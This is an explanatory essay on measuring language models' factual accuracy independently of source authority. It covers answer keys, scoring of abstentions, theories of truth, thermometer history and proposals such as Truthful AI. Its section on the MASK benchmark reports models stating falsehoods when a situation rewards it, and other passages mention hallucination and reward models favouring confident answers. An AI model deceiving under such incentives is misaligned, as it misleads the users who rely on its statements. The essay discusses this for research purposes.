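# Measuring the factual accuracy of language models without relying on the authority of their sources

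## Where source authority enters a test of accuracy

The factual accuracy of a language model is the share of factual questions that it answers correctly. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in reply to text. To measure its accuracy, researchers usually ask it a list of questions and compare its replies with an answer key, the set of answers that the test counts as correct. The people who write the key generally look up the answers in an encyclopedia, a newspaper, the website of a public agency or the work of an expert body. Source authority is the standing that leads people to accept such a source's claims without checking them.

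Relying on a source for the correct answer does no harm on many questions, such as the capital of France. But when the source is wrong, the test rewards a model that repeats the mistake and penalizes one that gives the correct answer. Developers often train models on the same sources that test writers consult, so models may repeat those mistakes. Such a test can't fairly assess whether filtering makes models more or less accurate.

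### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first of two stages in building a language model. Software works through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word. The result is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that large collections of text contain many factual errors and that base models copy some of them. OpenAI explains in its summary of the research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that pretraining text carries no labels for true and false, so a model can learn a popular error as strongly as a popular truth.

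Filtering out false statements from the training text could solve only part of this problem. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that a base model will make errors even if everything in its training text is true. For example, no model can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

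Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Human raters or other models compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the higher-rated ones. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse certain requests.

### Four points at which someone judges the sources

Developers start making judgements about sources when they select training data. Raw web text is full of boilerplate, stray code and pornography, so developers filter it. They commonly use a classifier (a small sorting program) to keep pages that resemble a collection they already consider good. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles among the material usually counted as "high-quality", but notes that the term has no clear definition.

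What such a filter selects is not obvious in advance. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its model of 2020. They trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web pages apart from random web text. They then ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. Subject matter had a large effect: among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, those about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points above those about food. A filter of this kind picks out text that reads like a respected source, which is not the same as text that is true. (The reliability ratings came from a website that grades news outlets,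 so this finding itself leans on source authority.)

Post-training introduces a different set of judges. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models learn the raters' frequent preference for confident, fluent answers. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This probably improves accuracy, but someone has to decide what counts as a misconception or a conspiracy theory.

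Along with the user's question, the model also receives instructions from the developer who built the product. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a document OpenAI publishes, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It sets an order of precedence: OpenAI's own rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI explains that developers and users can override most of the guidelines within limits the company sets. A developer could presumably use that freedom to favour some sources over others, and a user who saw only the answers might never know.

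Source authority enters a test of accuracy most visibly through the answer key. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with an answer key prepared more carefully than most. One paid trainer wrote each question and answer with a link to a supporting web page, and a second trainer answered it independently. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was still among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions. When a third trainer answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, the researchers traced 2.8% of the answers to real faults in the data, including ambiguous questions and contradictions between reputable sources. For example, Wikipedia and History.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's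 retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

The model's reply must then be compared with the key, usually by a judge model, a language model that marks the answers of other models. Judge models seem fairly reliable on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the judge on two. Longer answers are harder to mark. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), took reference answers to 100 questions and damaged each in four steps, for instance by moving the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August. Scores from judge models fell as the damage grew, but they tracked it less closely than scores from a method that splits an answer into single claims and checks each one. The reference answers, which came mostly from Wikipedia, served as the key, so the experiment shows how well a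 grader notices departures from the key but not whether it would notice an error in the key.

### Accuracy, honesty, calibration and faithfulness

People often run accuracy together with three other properties, and a model can have any of them while lacking accuracy.

A model is honest when it says what it internally treats as true, even if that is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by asking for a fact neutrally several times, to establish what the paper calls the model's belief, and then asking in a situation that rewards a false statement. A model that gives the correct US poverty rate when asked neutrally, but a false figure when drafting a press statement, is accurate but dishonest, while one that sincerely repeats a popular misconception is honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate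 (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The honesty figures depend on a judge model whose verdicts matched human labels 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between the two correlations.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers can also estimate confidence by repeating a question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that OpenAI's o1-preview was close to calibrated. The frequency of its most common answer roughly matched the chance that the answer was correct, even though the model got only 42.7% of the questions right. Post-training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show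 good calibration in the base model and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user supplies. For example, at most one of the two published dates for Nixon's retirement is correct. If a model is given a page with a wrong date and summarises it exactly, the summary will be faithful to the page but will get the date wrong.

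Honesty and faithfulness are appealing here because a researcher can measure either without an answer key, but neither measurement shows whether the model's belief or the document is true.

### One hundred questions, two models

Even with a perfect answer key, "more accurate" can mean different things. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and abstains on 5 by saying it does not know or declining to answer. Model B gets 40 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 48.

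| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 53% | 77% |
| Non-hallucination rate | abstentions ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 10% | 80% |
| F-score | harmonic mean of the first two measures | 51% | 53% |
| Net score | right − wrong, per 100 questions | 5 | 28 |

Model A has the higher accuracy but does worse on every other measure. The non-hallucination rate is the share of questions on which a model abstained, out of those it did not answer correctly. Wei and colleagues use the F-score as a single summary figure, and here the models' F-scores are nearly equal.

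The choice between the models depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, A scores 50 − 45*L* and B scores 40 − 12*L*. B scores higher when *L* exceeds about 0.3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). The net score sets *L* at 1, which suits a user who wants an answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. Model A is the better choice only for someone who would accept guesses with less than about a one-in-four chance of being right, as a quiz contestant might but a patient reading about drug doses probably would not.

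Most tests measure plain accuracy, which carries no penalty for a wrong answer. In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Real models differ in much the same way as A and B. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, its o4-mini got 24% of questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in early September 2026, one model had the highest net score, another had the highest accuracy, and a third had the lowest rate of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly.

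### Three senses of "less filtered"

A less filtered model may have less selective pretraining data, less training to refuse requests, or fewer editorial instructions from its developer. These vary independently. A base model has had no refusal training, but its pretraining text may have been strictly filtered. A developer that advertises a chatbot as unfiltered and truth-seeking, as xAI has done with Grok, may have loosened only the instructions.

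To find out whether the selection of pretraining data matters, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in their training text. This is expensive and easy to get wrong. A filter that discards pages also discards facts, some of which may occur nowhere else. A difference in accuracy could therefore come from the amount of text rather than its reliability.

Measuring the effect of trained refusals requires comparing two versions of the same model and counting abstentions separately, so that lucky guesses aren't mistaken for knowledge. If model B stopped abstaining and guessed on all 48 questions it had abstained on, 11 lucky guesses would raise its accuracy to 51%, above model A's, though it would know nothing new. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the opposite change, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received the same reward for admitting uncertainty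 as for a correct answer. On one set of questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. Its overall accuracy fell slightly, while its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Critics and defenders of filtering could therefore both cite this model, depending on which measure they chose.

Editorial instructions take the fewest resources to study because the researcher doesn't need to train a model, only to ask the same model the same questions under two sets of instructions. Outsiders can do this only if they can see or control the instructions, and with commercial chatbots they often can't.

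### What a method has to be able to show

All of the scores in the table depend on the key being correct. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of the 100 questions, and that each time model A gave the key's wrong answer and model B gave the true one. Model A then has 47 right and model B has 43, so A's lead shrinks from ten points to four. Six such questions would put B ahead. This is the extreme case, since real models would not divide so neatly, but no one could detect it from the score sheet.

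Writing the answer key more carefully does not necessarily help. The safeguards in SimpleQA catch errors from a careless trainer or a single bad page, but not a mistake that Wikipedia shares with a second website, because every trainer who looks will find the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues also dropped questions on which their trainers disagreed, and Ren and colleagues left out facts that are widely debated. Both rules make grading more reliable, but they also remove many of the questions on which someone might seriously suspect that the respected sources are wrong.

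A method that measures accuracy without relying on source authority must be able to show that a model is right where respected sources are wrong. It may never produce that result, because the sources may be right every time. It must also be able to show that the model is wrong and the sources are right, or a model could earn credit merely by disagreeing with them. SimpleQA fails the first requirement because it counts any answer that contradicts its answer key as wrong.

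## What "true" can mean for a system trained on human text

Anyone who tries to show that a model is right and its sources are wrong assumes that truth is more than what respected sources accept. Most people would accept this without argument, but philosophers have not always done so. Evaluators would measure quite different things depending on which of the main philosophical accounts of truth they adopted.

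### Four accounts of truth

According to the correspondence theory, a statement is true if it matches how things are. An evaluator using this theory would compare a model's answers with the world, for example by measuring a bridge or counting ballots. An answer key is only a stand-in for the world and may be wrong. The theory is close to common sense but offers little practical guidance because, as *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) points out, it defines what a statement must match but not how anyone could check the match.

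Coherence theorists hold that a statement is true if it belongs to a consistent system of beliefs. An evaluator who accepts this view would look for contradictions among a model's answers, and between those answers and a wider body of accepted belief. The usual objection is that a carefully plotted novel is coherent too. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) applies this objection to language models in general, arguing that training rewards text that fits the patterns of the training corpus and does not require it to be true. Fitting those patterns is a weaker condition than coherence in the philosophers' sense, because people contradict one another and a model that imitates all of them will contradict itself. For this reason, *Are language models rational?* (2024) concludes that norms of logical consistency do not apply to a model fresh from pretraining.

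*The Pragmatic Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two classic versions of the theory. C.S. Peirce proposed that true beliefs are those people will accept at the end of inquiry, and William James proposed defining truth by usefulness. An evaluator who follows Peirce would check which answers survive years of further investigation. One who follows James would have people act on the answers and see whether the repair works or the program runs. Both are good tests, but neither seems to be what "true" means. For example, a driver who overestimates the danger of a road may arrive more safely because of that false belief.

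Deflationists think these theories all mistakenly assume that truth has a nature to discover (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). On their view, calling "snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white. An evaluator would then have no general property to measure and would have to check each question separately, looking at snow for one and at election returns for another. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) adopts a minimal view of this kind because it is compatible with most other theories of truth.

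The choice between these accounts rarely affects how anyone should mark an answer about a date or a boiling point. It would matter if truth were a form of consensus, a kind of theory that *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) recommends for language models, partly because they have no sense organs. On a simple version of that theory, an evaluator would poll the community of speakers, and a model could never be right when all of them disagreed with it. But a lack of sense organs limits how a model can find things out without changing what makes its sentences true. For example, a blind man's statement that the light is on is true or false in the same way as anyone else's.

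### Checking sources against sources

To check whether an encyclopedia is reliable, a tester who accepts the common-sense view has to compare its entries with the facts, and she will probably consult another source to learn those facts. Philosophers call a general version of this difficulty the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus and states it as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can we tell which propositions are true? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first.

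The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem of the criterion in the 20th century, recognised three responses to it. A methodist assumes a criterion and applies it to particular claims. SimpleQA's rule that supporting pages must come from at least two websites is an example. A particularist starts with particular claims that seem certain and judges criteria by how well they handle them. A sceptic says that we need a criterion to identify what we know, but must already know something to choose a criterion, so we can do neither. Chisholm thought all three responses begged the question, including the sceptic's, which assumes that neither step can come first. He preferred particularism because it at least allows progress, but he denied that the problem had a solution.

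Particularism suggests that a tester could start with facts that nobody seriously doubts, see which sources get them right, and trust those sources on everything else. The last step is weak because nearly every source agrees on the undoubted facts, so they do little to separate good sources from bad ones. A newspaper that prints every football score correctly may still mislead its readers about a war.

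The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes reflective equilibrium, a method of starting with both particular beliefs and general principles and revising whichever fits worst until the whole makes the most sense. Wei and colleagues did a little of this when they found that some of a trainer's disagreements with their answer key came from faults in the key.

William Alston, another American philosopher, identified a related difficulty that he called epistemic circularity. Someone might argue that eyesight is reliable because on Monday she seemed to see a dog and there was a dog, on Tuesday she seemed to see a bus and there was a bus, and so on. Her conclusion isn't among her premises, so the argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, but she used her eyes to establish that the dog and the bus were there. Alston allowed that such an argument might still justify its conclusion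 if eyesight is in fact reliable. But a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way, by using the crystal ball to confirm its past readings.

A website that rates newspapers by checking them against other newspapers has a similar problem, but a less serious one, because a tester can use evidence from outside the press, while nobody can do without perception altogether. She can look up a population figure in the original census returns, or melt a compound and read the temperature. Anyone who accepts perception, memory and reasoning can check almost any single entry in an encyclopedia, given enough time and money. For a test with thousands of questions, the main obstacle is that checking every answer this way would take too much of both. Some events also leave no evidence except what people wrote about them, so claims about those events are harder to check independently of written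 sources.

### What the history of thermometers offers

Scientists once faced a version of this problem with temperature, and they made progress on it. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To make a thermometer, an instrument maker marked the level of the liquid in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between into equal steps. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the two marked points and disagreed between them. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce some of the figures:

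| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The equal steps on a thermometer are correct only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. To find out which liquid does, one would need to know the true temperature at each step, which requires a thermometer already known to be correct. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. One could avoid it by declaring that each liquid defines its own kind of temperature, or by choosing a standard by convention, but neither would satisfy someone who thinks temperature is a real property.

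In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other. A body has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers give different readings, at least one must be wrong. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault could therefore reject mercury as a precise standard at high temperatures without knowing the true temperature. Air thermometers passed the test, but this did not prove that they were correct.

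Chang sees this as part of a wider pattern he calls epistemic iteration, which the HPS Podcast summarises as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct it. People first accepted thermometers because their readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Later they used thermometers to correct touch, for example to show that a cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer hardly changes temperature. Scientists also revised the thermometer's fixed points when they learned that water boils at different temperatures under different air pressures.

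This is an encouraging precedent for testing language models because it shows that people can improve a measuring instrument beyond the standard they started with. A strict reading of the problem of the criterion seems to rule that out. A tester can start with ordinary reference works, find where they conflict with each other or with direct observation, and end up with an answer key better than any of them. Rewording a question is a rough counterpart to Regnault's test. If the model then gives a different date for the same event, the tester can tell without an answer key that at least one of the dates is wrong.

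The parallel is weaker in other respects. Newspapers copy from news agencies, encyclopedias cite newspapers, and models learn from all of them, so their agreement may show only that they share a source, whereas mercury and air thermometers do not get their readings from each other. Temperature also varies smoothly, so a thermometer that is correct at 50 degrees is probably about right at 51. Factual questions have no such ordering, and a source that is excellent on chemistry may be poor on the politics of its own country. Finally, a model that gives the same false date however the question is worded would pass Regnault's test, so the method is better at exposing unreliable instruments than at confirming that others are reliable.

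### Text as testimony

During pretraining, a language model learns about the world from text rather than by measuring it directly. Most of that text is testimony, the philosophical term for what people tell one another. Testimony is evidence about the world because people are more likely to write that a bridge has closed if it has closed. But what they write also depends on what interests them, what they fear to say, and what they have read elsewhere. For example, newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings. A model that predicts such text perfectly will have learned what people write about flying, but estimating how safe flying is would require correcting for what they leave out.

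Philosophers disagree about when a listener should believe testimony. David Hume thought people are entitled to trust it only because experience has shown them that reports of a given kind usually turn out true. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought trust is the natural starting point and people need a reason to withhold it. The difficulty for Hume is that nobody has personally checked more than a small fraction of what others have told them. Reid's position can seem too trusting, since a reader of the entire web who believed everyone by default would quickly believe contradictory things. Neither position describes pretraining, because learning to predict text involves no decision to believe any of it.

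Evans and colleagues illustrate the result with GPT-3, which answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that people use 10% of their brains. Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions with its own curated answer key. Evans and colleagues argue that models make such errors because they do the training task well, so a larger model trained the same way would keep making them. They call this argument speculative. They also note that people write "I don't know" when they lack an answer, so a model that imitates them learns to say it on questions they couldn't answer, rather than on those it can't answer itself.

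A model might be more accurate if it learned which writers tend to be right. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) treats the training text as the work of many writers with different beliefs and styles, and proposes that models group them into "personas". For example, the BBC and *The New York Times* fall into one group because they share beliefs and a formal style. If accurate writers resemble one another, a model could imitate the group even on topics where it has seen little text. But the paper leaves open whether such a group represents truth or only the surface features of truthful writing. If it represents only surface features, the model has learned a form of source authority, and would presumably also treat a falsehood as true if it were written in a formal style.

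The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and two of his points apply to language models. He thought that a track record was probably the best evidence, because everyone can eventually check some expert claims. Only an astronomer can calculate an eclipse decades ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. He also argued that experts who merely repeat another expert add no support, however many of them there are. Language models trained on much the same text are at some risk of repeating one another in this way.

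### Whether a model asserts anything

Some philosophers deny that a model offers testimony at all. On many accounts, asserting something means vouching for it, and a parrot that squawks "it's raining" vouches for nothing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), argue that ChatGPT's falsehoods are neither lies nor hallucinations but bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). Unlike a liar, Frankfurt's bullshitter may be saying something true. He misrepresents what he is doing, because he appears to be reporting facts but doesn't care whether he is. Hicks and colleagues hold that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which requires indifference to truth but no intention to deceive. On their view, its true answers are bullshit too, because they come from the same process.

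Sarah Fisher, a philosopher of language, replied in the same year that a model can produce bullshit in this sense but need not, because suitable guardrails could assess a claim before the user sees it. *Are language models rational?* gives a different reason not to judge all models alike: further training for truthfulness can give a model the function of producing true text, even though pretraining does not. This seems right in principle, but a developer who rewards answers that raters believe gives the model only the function of producing such answers.

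The case for treating all outputs alike also weakens when a model can check its work. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* contrasts a model that makes up a plausible citation from the patterns of academic writing with one that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. The facts have no chance to correct the citation before it appears, but a failed test can correct the program. *Incentives or Ontology?* makes a similar distinction in stronger terms. It claims that no amount of reward can give a model the ability to track truth without independent access to constraints from the world. Even if this is correct about a model working from memory alone, it says much less about current chatbots that search the web and run code. (Web search gives access mostly to more testimony.)

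We can measure accuracy without settling this dispute. A thermometer's reading can be wrong even though the thermometer asserts nothing and has no concern for truth. But the dispute does affect how far we should generalise from a score. If a model gets 80% on a test because its training text happened to contain the right answers, the score is a poor guide to its accuracy on questions that people write about badly or not at all. The score should be a better guide if the model reached its answers by a process that responds to evidence.

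### Recording that someone said it

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has proposed training AI to distinguish between what someone wrote and what is true. His group's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appearing in the training data. Someone certainly wrote the sentence, but whether it is true is a separate question, and an AI that only imitates people doesn't need to distinguish between the two.

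*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the fact that someone made a claim from whether the claim is true. Before training, software would convert most ordinary text into records of the form "someone claimed *x*", with the source and date. It would reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. The truth of *x* becomes a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer. The trained Predictor would estimate the probability of *x* given all the records, including the record that someone claimed it.

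Suppose that a claim starts with even odds of being true, and that a newspaper is twice as likely to print it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability that it is true to 67%. Ten reports from newspapers that investigated independently double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If all ten copied one news agency, the probability stays at 67%. An ordinary text predictor is trained on the same sentence ten times in both cases and learns to repeat it. A system that models where claims come from could tell the cases apart, and could in principle identify a widely repeated claim as false.

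The result depends on the figure of 2 and on knowing who copied whom. The Predictor would have to learn both from the data, starting from prior assumptions about how sources behave. Those assumptions could also bring in source authority, as could the decision about which records count as direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the data adversarially. If a censor had removed every denial of *x*, the data would mislead even a perfect reasoner. They acknowledge that their Predictor can be honest and still wrong if its data are insufficient or its prior is bad.

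The paper states what converting text into claims must accomplish but gives no algorithm for doing it, so there is no system yet whose answers anyone could compare with an ordinary model's.

### Where an accuracy score makes sense

These difficulties affect some questions more than others. Much of the argument about whether a chatbot is accurate or biased comes from treating different kinds of question as if they were the same. Most of the examples below are adapted from cases Evans and colleagues discuss.

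| Kind of question | Example | What an evaluator can score |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | What is the capital of France? | Accuracy against a key |
| Contested fact | Do minimum wage laws reduce employment? | The confidence the model expresses and its account of the evidence |
| Vague or dependent on a definition | Is Mount Everest the biggest mountain in the world? | Accuracy, once the question says what "biggest" means |
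| Value judgement | Should the government raise the minimum wage? | Only the factual claims in the reply |

Evans and colleagues count a question as settled when it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. This definition refers to investigators rather than institutions, which is better than relying on an encyclopedia, though someone still has to decide who has investigated thoroughly. It also distinguishes public dispute from ambiguous evidence. Powerful groups dispute evolution, but the evidence for it is not ambiguous. Questions can also change category. It is now settled that smoking causes cancer, but in the 1950s that claim was against the interests of influential companies.

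On contested questions such as the minimum wage, careful people hold contradictory views without any of them making an obvious mistake. An answer key that marks one view as correct measures agreement with whoever wrote it. An evaluator can still penalise overconfidence and check related settled claims, such as what a particular survey of economists found. For some uncertain questions, the evaluator can also compare the model's probability with a reasonable estimate. For example, past records can be used to estimate the chance of rain in a certain town on a given day next year.

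Vague questions are often factual questions that are badly worded. Whether Everest is the biggest mountain depends on what "biggest" means, since Everest is the tallest mountain but not the one with the largest volume. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each meaning by how likely a listener is to have understood it. If 90% of listeners think of height and 10% of volume, the claim that Everest is the biggest would score 0.9. Writing a clearer question is usually easier. Truth pluralists, who think that what makes a claim true may vary by subject, would expect some of these differences to be more than differences in wording. A test writer can use the distinctions without deciding whether the pluralists are right.

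Value judgements raise the problem of the criterion again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael DePaul's moral version of it: which actions are right, and what are the criteria of right action? Even if moral facts exist, people do not agree on enough moral judgements to calibrate a test against them. An accuracy score for value judgements would measure how closely the model's values match the test writer's.

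A high score on settled questions is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles contested ones, where accusations of bias usually arise. A developer who cites that score in response to a complaint about contested questions has not addressed the complaint.

### Truthfulness standards and the fear of an official arbiter

*Truthful AI* proposes that society hold AI systems to standards of truthfulness, with institutions to apply them. Evans and colleagues prefer this to a standard of honesty, which would forbid a system from stating what it doesn't believe. Beliefs are hard to identify in an AI system, and a system that gains from stating a falsehood could satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe it.

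Nobody has a complete list of falsehoods, however, so the proposed standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators first estimate how likely a statement is to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation. They then ask whether comparable AI systems would have done better. If a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type, and nearly all similar systems would describe the hat more accurately, the claim is negligent. Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on particular statements afterwards. The evaluators could be panels of experts, AI systems, or decentralised groups modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes.

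Evans and colleagues acknowledge that an institution that rules on which statements are true invites comparison with the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In one scenario they describe, a government appoints sympathetic judges, who make politicised rulings. Later judges follow those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the same body has approved, so the original errors persist for a long time. Evans and colleagues also worry that the rules, which would restrict only AI speech, could lead to controls on what people say.

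Their main safeguard is to let an AI system express almost any opinion if it adds suitable caveats. For example, it could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it adds that nearly every scientist disagrees. They would treat a ban on even a heavily caveated opinion as a warning sign. They also want rulings to rest on evidence rather than precedent and to remain open to revision. If a condemned statement turns out to be true, they want penalties reversed where possible. They suggest having several bodies make the rulings, or a decentralised one, but concede that more bodies mean more chances for some group to capture one.

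These safeguards would probably prevent the worst outcome, in which a machine cannot make a true but unwelcome statement. They do less to help the bodies judge accuracy when respected sources are wrong. A model must hedge when it contradicts an accepted mistake, but may repeat the mistake without hedging. Comparing it with other systems adds to the imbalance, because none of them looks negligent if they all learned the same error from the same text. Evans and colleagues see a version of this problem in systems that share an incentive to mislead, and suggest that evaluators build their own system for comparison. That system would probably share the error unless the evaluators trained it on different evidence.

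The scheme also needs evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Evans and colleagues thought in 2021 that a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, but they expected this to change. Once it does, evaluators must either penalise claims they cannot check, which deprives users of the system's better understanding, or accept them, which lets the system lie without penalty.

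## Benchmarks whose answers come from curated sources

Benchmark writers already make the kind of rulings on truth that *Truthful AI* would have official bodies make, though only for the questions in each test. The benchmarks differ mainly in who writes the answer key and which sources that person must follow.

### How the main benchmarks make their keys

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* that Lin and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and raters with no special expertise labelled them, so common sense should settle any dispute about the answer key. Newer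 models do so well on TruthfulQA that it no longer separates them, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025).

SimpleQA was meant to be harder, so its trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. Haas and colleagues, at Google, found the benchmark repetitive (119 questions were about when a Colombian municipality was founded) and some of its answers incorrect. They cut its 4,326 questions to 1,000. First they removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled one another, which left 2,664. They dropped another 809 because the publisher of a supporting page had restricted its use by AI developers, then balanced the subjects, which left 1,218. Next they compared the original pages with the answers of models that could search the web. Where the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous, they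 corrected the entry if they could and otherwise deleted it, which removed 145 more. Finally, they discarded 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly.

Haas and colleagues also loosened the grading of numbers. The judge model had marked a reply wrong for giving Edinburgh Castle 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, when the figure in the key was 2,111,578. The new key allows an error of about 5% for a figure that large. Models with web search get nearly every question right, which is unsurprising because the key came from pages that a search engine can find. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for models working from memory.

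Longer answers need a different method because one biography may contain dozens of claims. For *FActScore* (2023), researchers asked three models to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts (short statements containing one piece of information) and checked each against English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, and the three models scored 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. A true statement that Wikipedia omits counts against the model. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes, the score measures only precision, so a model that writes two safe sentences can beat one that writes a full, mostly accurate biography.

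The annotation cost about $4 per biography, so later researchers usually automate it. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a program retrieves passages from a copy of Wikipedia and a language model decides whether they support a claim. Automation adds errors. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two researchers independently labelled a sample of 300 claims. Among the claims they agreed on, their labels matched only 76% of the automatic "supported" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 78% of the "unsupported" ones.

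SAFE, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, uses web search instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits the answer into claims, searches for each one and judges whether the results support it. A claim can count as supported without appearing in an encyclopedia, but the search engine's ranking largely determines which sources the claim is checked against.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests from Google and averages their scores. One covers questions about images, another allows web search, and a third measures faithfulness to a supplied document. The fourth, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory.

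The answer key for FACTS Parametric began with answers that Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro produced using web search. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported Gemini's answer and five other models all failed to give that answer from memory. Three people then checked each answer against the web. They had to mark it inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the topic was disputed. They could correct some faulty entries but had to reject a question if they found no Wikipedia page supporting its answer.

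Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are widely assumed to train on it, so the test would show how well models recall what they have read. Wikipedia suits that purpose, but using it as the answer key makes the score a less direct measure of accuracy about the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped choose the questions and also grades the replies. Cheng and colleagues compared its grading with that of a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and got the same rankings. This is reassuring about the grading, but it doesn't test whether Gemini's part in choosing the questions favours Google's models.

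In one example from the image test, a photograph showed a Mexican locomotive that, according to the key, dated from 1949. One model replied that the design dated from 1939 and this particular engine from 1945. The judge model marked the reply as a contradiction because it didn't match the key. That verdict may well be correct, but the judge only compared dates and didn't investigate the locomotive's history.

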